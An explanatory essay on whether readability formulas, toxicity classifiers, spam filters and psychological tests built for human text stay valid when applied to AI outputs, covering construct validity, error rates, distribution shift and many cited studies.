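# Human-Built Tests and Filters Applied to AI Outputs: What Stays Valid and How to Check

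## What it means for an instrument to be valid, and how a new population can break it

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. People who build or study these models have to judge far more output than anyone could read, and they do much of this with instruments made for human writing and human respondents. An instrument is any test, formula, classifier or filter that turns text or behaviour into a score or a decision. Borrowing one saves years of work, but its makers checked it on people, and some of what they could assume about people may be false of a model.

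Spam filters keep unwanted messages out of a mailbox. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes an early one, trained on mail that people had sorted by hand. It weighted the two possible mistakes differently, since losing a real message usually does more harm than letting junk through. Plagiarism detectors help teachers and publishers catch copied work by comparing a submission with a store of earlier documents. Their makers tested them mostly on documents whose copied passages they already knew. Readability formulas help catch texts that their readers cannot follow, using measures such as word and sentence length. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) derived new versions of three such formulas for enlisted US Navy personnel.

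Toxicity classifiers flag abuse in online discussion. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 for online comments and will shut down at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which apply it to language models. Psychological questionnaires, unlike the other instruments, describe how people differ from one another rather than protect anyone in particular. Each has a target population, the people for whom its makers built and checked it. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use the example of a personality test whose target population is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

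### Constructs and cues

None of these instruments directly measures what its users care about. A readability formula computes a score from syllables and full stops, but its users want to know whether readers will understand the page. Understanding is the construct, the property the instrument is meant to measure, and the syllables and full stops are cues to it. The classic definition of a construct, from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), is "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

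Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* applies the principles of validity for psychological tests to any summary of observed regularities, including measures of groups, institutions and even the quality of artistic products. A spam filter can therefore count as a test, and so can a measure of toxicity, even though toxicity is an attribute of a comment and not of a person.

To show how researchers can tell whether a cue tracks a construct, Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test X. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is a fact, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may sweat over exams too. The investigator then finds that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity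 brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people's thinking suffers under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. Support for the anxiety interpretation comes from this web of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network.

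All the evidence in that network is about people, and a language model lacks the palms and fraternity brothers that some of it depends on. A model can fill in test X and receive a score, but none of the evidence that the score measures anxiety applies to the model. Likewise, if a classifier's makers checked its cues against readers' judgements of human comments, that evidence doesn't apply to comments written by a model.

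Messick describes two general ways a score can fail to reflect its construct. One is construct underrepresentation, where the instrument is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where things unrelated to the construct affect the score. This variance can raise scores as well as lower them. For example, a reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage. Language models seem to be an extreme case of this problem, since their training text may well include the passage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a related danger in experiments where people work with AI help, which is that the AI can raise their scores through superficial fluency or length.

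Reliability, the consistency of a score across repeated or equivalent measurements, is separate from validity. Even software can lack it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without version numbers or a change log. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of the API to rescore the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing whether models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 per cent.

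Good reliability is weak evidence of validity. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency, meaning strong agreement among a test's own items, may even lower validity. They mention a test of reasoning about data on which scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Items that share this response bias will agree strongly with one another.

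### Validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

An instrument such as Perspective API or a personality test can support many inferences, and some may hold while others fail. Cronbach and Meehl therefore thought it naive to ask simply whether a test is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In their example, the engineering score on a vocational questionnaire predicts who will be working as an engineer 19 years later. This is good evidence for the engineering score but weak evidence for the management score, because interest in engineering may settle early and interest in management late.

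Messick argues that a score depends on who is responding and in what setting, as well as on the questions, so validity belongs to the score's meaning and is not a fixed property of the instrument. Whether that meaning holds in another group is, he writes, "a persistent and perennial empirical question".

Three American associations, of educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME), made this the professional norm. The current edition of their *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from 2014, defines validity by how well research findings and theory justify reading the scores in a particular way for a particular purpose. It rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Anyone who interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation and, if necessary, collect new evidence. A laboratory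 that runs chatbot replies through a classifier for online comments must therefore justify that use itself, and the classifier's record on comments is not enough. A joint committee, listed in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), is revising the 2014 text. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and machine learning.

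Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a way to put the principle to work: write out the whole argument that leads from the response to the conclusion, and then ask how plausible each step is. Suppose a developer announces that model A is safer than model B because A's replies have a lower average toxicity score. For that to follow,

- the scores must agree with the labels that human annotators would give to the replies;
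- the annotators' labels must match the definition of toxicity;
- the replies in the sample must resemble those that users will get;
- and lower toxicity must amount to greater safety, which no quantity of toxicity labels can establish.

Hartmann and colleagues found a problem with the annotators' labels that exists even before the classifier is applied to machine-written text. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it has either feature alone. So the labels on which Jigsaw trained the classifier do not quite match the definition that users read.

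Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that support for an interpretation of scores does not by itself justify a particular use of them. Perspective scores might rank replies by rudeness well enough but still be a poor basis for deciding which documents to delete from a training corpus.

Some critics object to any definition of validity that mentions use, because it combines the question of what a score means with the question of whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition, arguing that people design tests for particular purposes, so validity research has to ask whether a test is adequate for those purposes. The critics are right that the two questions can have different answers, and Kane himself accepts that an interpretation of a score may hold up even when a particular use of it does not. For borrowed instruments, though, Shepard's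 view seems more practical. The borrower has changed the population and usually the purpose, which puts the evidence from the old setting about what scores mean in doubt.

Validity also comes in degrees, and sometimes one can put rough numbers on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test of creativity, defined to exclude knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, at least 16 per cent of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that does reflect creativity. That share therefore lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range. Few borrowed instruments come with a comparable estimate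 for model outputs.

### Counting the errors

For an instrument that makes yes-or-no decisions, the evidence usually starts with a table of counts. In this made-up example, a toxicity classifier has scored 1,000 chatbot replies and careful readers have labelled every one.

| | Truly toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

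The base rate, the share of replies that truly are toxic, is 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of toxic replies that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 0.95. The false positive rate is what remains, 0.05. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 125, or 0.64. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

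F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

F1 leaves out the 855 harmless replies that the classifier correctly did not flag, because counting them can make a weak classifier look good. Plain accuracy, which does count them, is 93.5 per cent in this table, but a classifier that never flags anything would get 90 per cent.

Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold above which a reply counts as flagged. As the threshold rises, sensitivity falls or stays the same, and specificity rises or stays the same. A published F1 therefore applies to only one threshold, unless the researchers tested them all. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues that tested every threshold on tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective API's F1 never exceeded 0.33 when measured against human coders' judgements of political incivility. Researchers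 had been using its toxicity score to measure incivility, but Jigsaw designed the score for a slightly different construct, which may explain much of the poor result.

Scores are calibrated if, read as probabilities, they match the observed frequencies. For example, about 80 per cent of replies scored near 0.8 should be toxic. Perspective scores are not calibrated in ordinary use, because Jigsaw normalised them against a data set that was half toxic, and few real streams of text have that proportion.

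Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table, but precision, F1 and calibration combine the columns. They therefore depend on the proportion of replies that are toxic, and can change when a new set of texts has a different proportion.

### Three ways for the data to shift

Write x for a text and y for its true label, with 1 for toxic and 0 for not. The data on which people built an instrument follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each text together with each label. One can split it up in two ways:

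P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

Here P(x) describes which texts appear, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given text deserves the label. P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) describes what toxic or harmless texts look like. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution in use differs from the one the instrument's makers had. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) classified the types of shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, where they objected that nearly every author used a different name for the same idea.

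In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, chatbot replies are often much longer than the comments for which Jigsaw built Perspective API. Even if readers would judge a reply just as they would judge the same words in a comment, the API would miss an insult in the last paragraph of a long reply, because it scored only the first 501 characters of each input. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its published documentation omits this limit. More generally, sensitivity is an average over the toxic texts in the test set. If the instrument is then used on toxic texts of a different kind, the average changes, even though what counts as toxic has not.

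In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. Imagine a company that runs an ordinary spam filter over the drafts of its AI writing assistant. Very few of the drafts are scams, far fewer than in incoming mail, but suppose that the few scams read like scams anywhere and the rest like ordinary letters. Sensitivity and specificity then carry over intact. Precision falls, since almost everything the filter could wrongly flag is still there and most of what it could rightly flag has gone. Bayes' rule shows why the scores also need adjusting:

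P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

Label shift changes the prior odds but not the evidence in the text, which is the first factor on the right. In one of Moreno-Torres and colleagues' examples, a single measurement clusters around 1.5 for one class and around −1.5 for the other, with a variance of 0.5 within each class. When the classes are equally common, the best cut-off is 0. If the first class grows to 80 per cent, the prior odds rise from 1 to 4 and the best cut-off moves to about −0.23. Someone who knows the new base rate can make that correction without retraining anything, which makes label shift the mildest of the three.

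Concept shift is a change in P(y | x): the same text now deserves a different label. Members of a minority may use a reclaimed slur among themselves without harm. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, point out that a language model is never an in-group speaker. The string of characters is identical and the right label may have flipped. (Perspective API already flags too many reclaimed slurs in human text, as Hartmann and colleagues report, so on a model's output the same flag might turn out correct by luck.)

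Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three. In its pure form, P(x) does not change, so the classifier receives the same mixture of texts as before and flags the same share of them. Someone who watches only the inputs and the flags can't tell that the flags have become wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how texts relate to labels, and that some later phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples, has to supply the missing information. A more modern classifier does not necessarily help. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) cites a study of software that detects students who game a tutoring program, in which contemporary detectors had more trouble with newer data than classic ones built on decision trees.

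Both factors of the joint distribution can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such shifts rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Model outputs look like this case. A chatbot's reply is longer than a comment and comes from a different kind of speaker, and the base rate of abuse is probably different too. No formula can recover the labels from the scores alone in that situation, so someone has to read and label a sample of the new text.

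### What a borrowed score takes for granted

A model's score on a human-built instrument is meaningful only if certain assumptions hold. There are seven, but not every use needs all of them. On Kane's view, a claim needs support only for the steps it contains, so the owner of a spam filter can ignore assumptions about how respondents answer questionnaires.

1. The cues still track the construct. A user can ask a model for short sentences and get them, whether or not the explanation has become any clearer.

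2. Error rates and base rates carry over. Covariate shift threatens the error rates, label shift the base rate.

3. The text has the kind of source that the instrument can find. A plagiarism detector matches a passage to an earlier document, and a passage that a model has just composed may have no earlier document behind it.

4. The construct means the same when a machine speaks. The reclaimed slur is one case in which it may not.

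5. The instrument is independent of what it grades. Developers have used Perspective API to clean training data, and researchers have then used it to grade the models that came out. Cronbach and Meehl recall an old rule about coaching that applies here: if coaching improves performance on the test but not in school, the test is a poor measure of what the school cares about.

6. The respondent answers as people do. Psychologists have a formal version of this, measurement invariance, on which respondents with the same level of a trait answer alike whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues separate two ways for it to go wrong with a language model. The links between questions and trait, which psychologists estimated on people, may not hold for the model; or the trait itself, which psychologists abstracted from the behaviour of embodied and social beings, may be the wrong thing to look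 for.

7. Scores predict conduct. A model that describes itself as careful on a questionnaire may or may not take care when someone gives it a task, and the only way to find out is to give it the task.

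## Readability formulas: when surface cues stand in for understanding

A readability formula is the easiest place to examine the assumption that surface cues still track what a test is meant to measure, because the formula fits on one line and anyone can recompute a score by hand.

People score readability when readers could be harmed by a text they can't follow. The American Medical Association recommends that patient leaflets stay at or below the US sixth grade, roughly the level of an 11- or 12-year-old. Many leaflets are much harder to read. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, cite analyses in which average scores ranged from the 8th to the 15th grade. In clinical trials, readability also affects consent, since a volunteer who could not follow the leaflet has not given meaningful consent. Dodd, Rowland and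 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the small print*, give the recommended reading age for health information as 11. Some governments set readability standards for other public documents, and the same concern applies to leases, loan agreements and other consumer terms. Schools also use readability scores to match books to pupils.

To build a readability formula, a researcher takes passages on which readers have sat comprehension tests, counts a few features of each passage, and runs a regression to find the weights that best predict the test results. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known formula in 1948. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, quote him as saying that data on how easily adults read, and with how much interest, would have been far better than children's answers to test questions.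 Nobody had such data. The weights therefore reflect an association found in passages written by people, and no one fitted them to text from a language model, which can produce sentences of any length on request.

### The Flesch formulas, worked by hand

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Flesch-Kincaid Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

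A high Reading Ease score means an easy text. A score of 60 to 70 is supposed to suit readers aged 13 to 15, and a score under 30 is supposed to suit university graduates. The Grade formula, from the Navy study by Kincaid and colleagues, gives a US grade level, so a low score means an easy text.

A passage of 100 words, 150 syllables and 5 sentences has a grade of 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.9 and a Reading Ease of 59.6. Adding five full stops without changing any words lowers the grade to 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 6.0 and raises the Reading Ease to 69.8. That is a drop of almost four school years, and the passage now meets the medical association's recommendation.

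Splitting a long sentence may help readers by giving them less to hold in mind before the end. But it doesn't remove unfamiliar terms or supply missing explanations. If the editor also deletes a "because" or an "unless" so that the new sentences stand on their own, readers lose the link between a warning and its reason or condition. The deletion also lowers the grade a little further, because both words have more syllables than the average word in the passage.

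### Short words and false content

"Take two pills a day" and "Take ten pills a day" have the same score on both formulas. Shuffling the words within each sentence of a leaflet doesn't change its score either. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives "I think, therefore I am" as an example of simple words that need some thought, and a hand calculation puts it at grade 0.5. The paper's other example works less well. It describes Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as relatively readable under many formulas, but Flesch-Kincaid puts it at about grade 14.7. That score is high because three of the sentence's five words contain ten of its twelve syllables, not because the sentence is nonsense.

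Readability formulas don't measure whether the content is right, but this probably mattered less when people wrote the text. Someone who writes in short, plain sentences usually has a particular reader in mind, and so also drops jargon, explains what remains and checks that the text makes sense. Sentence length was informative partly because it accompanied these other habits. A model can produce the plain style without them, on any subject, whether or not the content is right.

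An early test, *FactPICO* (2024), had three models, now long out of date, write plain-language summaries of medical evidence and found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy. GPT-4 and Llama-2 added more false information than Alpaca, whose summaries were less simple. Later results are better on the whole but uneven. Krenn and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of AI-simplified patient material, in which most expert ratings of accuracy were high. In one of those studies, however, only 52 per cent of GPT-4's output for Spanish orthopaedic leaflets was factually correct. A readability score can't distinguish that output from an accurate leaflet in the same style.

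### Harder or easier, depending on the prompt

Several studies have found that model text scores as harder to read than the human text it imitates. The largest, *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025), gave open models the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, or the first 180 of a news story, and asked them to write the rest in the same style. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade for Wikipedia rose from 10.8 in the human articles to 12.4 in Llama 2's. For news, it rose from 12.6 to 12.7 with Llama 2 and 13.8 with a later Llama. The texts aren't fully comparable, because the prompt asked for added detail and historical context, and Llama 2's Wikipedia articles were nearly twice as long as the originals.

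Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, avoided that problem by asking GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise existing sentences without naming an audience. The revisions scored as harder to read than the originals on all six formulas. In *Not too long do read* (2025), very short AI summaries of scientific papers scored as harder than human summaries, and even harder than the abstracts they condensed. The pattern holds for newer models. According to *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* (2026), default answers had median reading grades from 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro to 16.4 for Qwen3-Max.

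Studies of patient leaflets seem to show the opposite. Most of the analyses Krenn and colleagues collected found that readability scores improved significantly after a model rewrote the leaflet, as did more than nine in ten of the analyses that scored GPT-4's rewrites on the Flesch-Kincaid scale.

Both findings can be true because the prompts differ. When Ju and colleagues asked models for an encyclopaedia article, the result was slightly more encyclopaedic in style than the original. When they asked for answers in the style of "Explain Like I'm Five", an online forum for simple explanations, the scores were instead lower than those of the human answers. They conclude that models overshoot the style of the domain. The prompt largely determines the mixture of texts that appears (P(x) in the previous section), so a readability score for "AI text" in general has no fixed meaning.

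*Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials* (2026) shows the prompt's effect within a single study, on breast cancer surgery. The first two columns below give the study's medians. The other two give sentence and word length, which are only approximate because they were calculated by solving the two Flesch equations with medians.

| | Grade | Reading Ease | Words per sentence | Syllables per word |
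|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online leaflets | 10.8 | 51.2 | 19 | 1.61 |
| ChatGPT, default | 10.0 | 42.9 | 11 | 1.81 |
| ChatGPT, told to simplify | 5.8 | 74.3 | 12 | 1.43 |

By grade, ChatGPT's default answers are slightly easier than the leaflets, but by Reading Ease they are harder. They seem to combine short sentences with long words, and Reading Ease gives relatively more weight to the words. Anyone wanting to show that AI text is easier than human text, or harder, could do it here by choosing the formula. The instruction to simplify then appears to have shortened the words and left the sentences about as they were. (Some of the short "sentences" may be bullet points. Researchers behind *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* (2026) removed bullets, tables and formatting marks from chatbot answers before scoring them, and two teams that clean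 the text differently can get different grades for the same answer.)

A requested style can easily be mistaken for a trait of the machine. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Large Language Models Generated Texts*, built a detector for AI-written academic prose that used readability scores among its features. They treated a low reading grade as a sign of machine authorship, citing patient education materials whose grade fell from 11.03 to 5.80 after ChatGPT simplified them. Huang and colleagues' revised Wikipedia articles would suggest treating a high grade as the sign instead.

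### Agreement with readers

If surface cues still tracked readability, the formulas would agree with human readers. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) tested 15 popular measures, from word counts to the Flesch formulas, and six that rely on language models. They compared each with human judgements across five English data sets, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In three of the six newer measures, an LLM judge graded the text in place of a human rater. Those three had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2 among all the measures, with 1 the best, while the best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6.

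Two of the data sets contained explanations of "why" questions written for different school levels, one by people and the other by GPT-4. Ignoring signs, Reading Ease correlated 0.58 with readers' judgements of the human explanations but only 0.35 with their judgements of GPT-4's. The LLM judge's correlation also fell, from 0.73 to 0.49, so GPT-4's explanations may just be harder to rank, whatever the method. Word count alone correlated 0.46 with judgements of GPT-4's explanations, better than any of the established formulas, but only 0.15 with judgements of the human ones. GPT-4 had apparently varied the length of its answers with the level, and readers' judgements followed length, which the Flesch formulas leave out.

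Belem and colleagues also coded the reasons readers gave for 90 of these judgements. Readers mentioned vocabulary most often, which gives the formulas some support. But they also judged a text's level by its topic ("a concept that will be brought up in chemistry classes in undergrad") or by whether it offered an analogy.

Agreement is even worse on plain-language summaries of science. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) used 60 summaries of ten papers, some written by experts and some by GPT-3, that readers had rated for ease of reading. Flesch-Kincaid scores had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, which means the two shared under 3 per cent of their variation. The five language models they tested as judges had correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. One expert summary described acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease" and explained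 why the scientists wanted a new test for it. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above, presumably because of the disease's long name.

LLM judges aren't a full replacement, though. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading news paragraphs in either the original version or one simplified by language teachers. They tested whether the change in readability score between versions predicted how much faster and more smoothly people read. Traditional formulas, two commercial systems and frontier models of 2025, including GPT-5, all predicted this poorly. Average word length and surprisal (how unpredictable each word is in its context) did better. An LLM judge's ratings can evidently match people's opinions of a text without predicting how smoothly they read it, so "readability" covers at least two constructs, and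 comprehension is a third.

Formulas can also miss an improvement that readers notice. *Large language models and artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of AI-written clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT rewrote doctors' letters for patients. Only one of five readability indices changed significantly, by about a year of schooling. Yet 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 for the new letters, compared with 2.61 for the originals. The sample is small and the ratings are self-reported, but the difference is large.

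### Strong and weak writers with the same score

Teachers and researchers sometimes use the same formulas in the opposite direction, treating a high grade level as a sign of mature writing. Susanto and colleagues collected compositions that 90 secondary students learning English in Hong Kong wrote with AI help. The first 44 students used early models that produced one or a few sentences at a time, and the other 46 had ChatGPT and other models of its time, which could produce whole articles. Students marked the model-written passages in colour. Two markers then scored content, language and organisation using the rubric of the local school-leaving exam.

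In the group with the stronger models, the markers' scores separated high, middle and low performers, but the readability indices were nearly the same for all three. The indices correlated with the share of text that came from the AI, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the markers' scores fell as that share rose. A high readability grade level therefore mostly meant that the student had pasted in a lot of model prose.

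The study can't show that AI help made the writing worse, because weaker students may have relied on it more. The groups are also hard to compare, since the first wrote stories and the second wrote feature articles. But neither problem makes the indices a valid measure of the student. Long words may once have been a fair sign of a learner's vocabulary, but they aren't when a chatbot can supply them to everybody.

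### Asking for a grade level

Many people now ask a model to rewrite text at a particular level, such as sixth grade. *Flesch or Fumble?* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2023) tested this kind of prompt with the ChatGPT of the time, adding detail in stages to get stories at Grade 2. With no grade in the prompt, the stories averaged grade 8.8. Naming the grade lowered the average to 5.2, and also naming the Flesch-Kincaid scale left it there. Adding that the scale looks at words, sentences and syllables lowered it to 4.6, although that detail describes how the text is scored and includes nothing about seven-year-old readers.

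Another early experiment from the same year suggests that the score may have little to do with the audience. In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) asked ChatGPT science questions on behalf of children and of adults, and its answers averaged 17.0 on Reading Ease for both. Yet a small classifier trained on answers from several models could tell the children's versions from the adults' almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.95. This result doesn't show what the differences were, and they may have been as trivial as a friendly greeting. The breast cancer study found that asking later versions of ChatGPT for simpler text does change the score.

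Asking a model to write at a set grade level means asking it to optimise the surface cues that the formula measures. Developers have done the same in training. *Keep it Simple* (2021) built Flesch-Kincaid into the score that its simplification system learned to maximise, because it is easy to compute. A good score then mainly shows that the model followed the instruction, and it loses most of its value as evidence about readers. Training a model against a toxicity classifier raises the same difficulty. In 30 of the 31 studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested whether a model could hit a set grade level. The models often missed. GPT-4 reached the sixth grade in 8 of 12 attempts and the fifth in 2 of 7, so the scores did at least measure compliance. In the four studies that also had experts judge whether the results were understandable, GPT-4's scores improved in all nine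 analyses, but the experts were satisfied in only three of six. None of the 31 studies tested the leaflets on lay readers.

Simplification can still help readers, and the best evidence comes from a study that didn't tune its system to the formula. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) had found that changes in Flesch-Kincaid had little correlation with human ratings of ease. They tuned a Gemini system against two other automatic checks, one for readability, guided by human ratings, and one for faithfulness to the original. These checks also rely on cues, and 824 rounds of tuning could have exploited their weaknesses. But the team then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts and answer questions about them. With the text in view, correct answers rose from 44.3 to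 48.2 per cent, and for biomedical papers the gain was 14.6 percentage points. The trial measured readers' comprehension directly, without relying on the checks used to produce the texts.

### When a rough screen is good enough

*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) observes that formulas still dominate applied research, and their users have a reasonable defence. A formula is free to run and gives a text the same score each time, provided the software counts syllables the same way. Anyone can see exactly which words and sentences produced the score, which an LLM judge doesn't allow. Scores also rise with difficulty on ordinary graded texts. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi scored 300 passages at five levels of the European scale for language learners and report averages of 3.3, 6.8, 6.9, 8.6 and 9.9, from the lowest level to the highest.

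Those averages also show that the screen is coarse. It easily separates a beginner's text from an advanced one, but the averages for the second and third levels differ by only a tenth of a grade.

The defence seems sound when nobody has written or prompted the text to meet the score, the gap is several grades wide, and a bad score leads only to a closer look. Default chatbot answers to patients meet these conditions, scoring at grade 12 or above against a target of 6. Some of that gap may still be harmless. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (2026) points out that answers about an adrenal disorder have to include words like "hyperaldosteronism". Replacing a one-syllable word with that one in a 100-word passage adds about 0.8 of a grade, but a patient with the condition probably already knows the word.

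The same study argues that agreement across formulas still points to a barrier to communication. I would give that agreement less weight than it seems to deserve, because most of the formulas rely on sentence length and some measure of word length, so they will often agree because they share these inputs.

When formulas that use different cues disagree, the disagreement can show an editor what to check. In *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), Flesch-Kincaid rated biomedical simplifications by two models, Mistral and QWen, as easier than the human version (grades 11.8 and 11.5 against 12.7). The Dale-Chall formula, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, rated the human version about three grades easier than either model's. An editor who saw both sets of scores would know to look at the vocabulary.

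A low readability score is weaker evidence than a high one, especially when someone asked for a low score, and it shouldn't be enough to approve a document that a person's health or consent depends on. For those documents, the practical alternative is to test how well readers understand them. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* measured how well people understood three versions of the consent form for one stroke-prevention trial.

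## Spam and phishing filters: error rates, thresholds and base rates

Unlike a readability formula, whose weights are fixed, a spam filter learns its weights from labeled mail and can be retrained when the mail changes. Retraining requires new labels, and people who adopt an existing filter often use it without retraining. They then assume that its error rates will be the same on the new messages, and often that the share of bad messages will be too.

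### How a filter learns from sorted mail

Early filters relied mostly on keyword patterns that people wrote by hand. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues) compares such patterns with naive Bayes, a method that counts words in mail somebody has already sorted. For example, a user might have sorted 1,000 messages into 400 spam and 600 ordinary ones.

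| Word | Spam containing it | Ordinary mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "recieve" (misspelt) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 10 |
| "account" | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 3 |
| "Tuesday" | 8 of 400 (2%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 0.2 |

For a new message, the filter starts with the odds of spam in the sorted mail, 400 to 600, and multiplies them by the ratio for each word it finds. A message with all three words gets

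400/600 × 10 × 3 × 0.2 = 4,

or odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. Now suppose the sender corrects the spelling, and that "receive" is equally common in both piles, so that its ratio is 1. The odds fall to 0.4 and the probability to 0.29, although the message makes the same request as before. (Real filters use far more words, and some also treat a word's absence as evidence.)

The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently within spam or within legitimate mail. "Click" and "here" often appear together, so the filter counts nearly the same evidence twice, and its probabilities come out too extreme. Users therefore treat the result as a score and choose a threshold. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos and colleagues considered how serious each kind of mistake was and concluded that the filter needed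 additional safety nets before anyone could rely on it.

Fluent AI text lacks some of the cues that filters learned from human spammers. Barracuda, which sells email security, reports in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that AI-written malicious mail is more formal and has fewer grammatical errors than human-written mail. Some of it also arrives in reworded variants, which weakens rules that depend on exact wording. The underlying study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and errors and have kept their old strategies.

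A scam still has to ask for something, so other cues remain and may grow stronger. In *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026) compared 5,000 human phishing messages with 4,986 from three language models. Phrases that call for action, such as "click" and "verify", were 2.8 times as common in the models' messages, and so were mentions of deadlines. Part of this difference comes from the prompts, which gave the models a pretext and an action to request. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) found that word frequencies in their model-written phishing were closer to those in legitimate mail than word frequencies in older phishing were. But they had generated the messages to get past existing filters. As with readability, the cues in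 AI text depend heavily on what the model was asked to write.

### Unwanted, fraudulent and machine-written mail

Spam filters look for mail that recipients don't want, and phishing filters look for mail that tries to trick them out of money or passwords. Machine-written mail isn't necessarily either. For example, a clinic's appointment reminder may be honest and welcome even if a chatbot wrote all of it.

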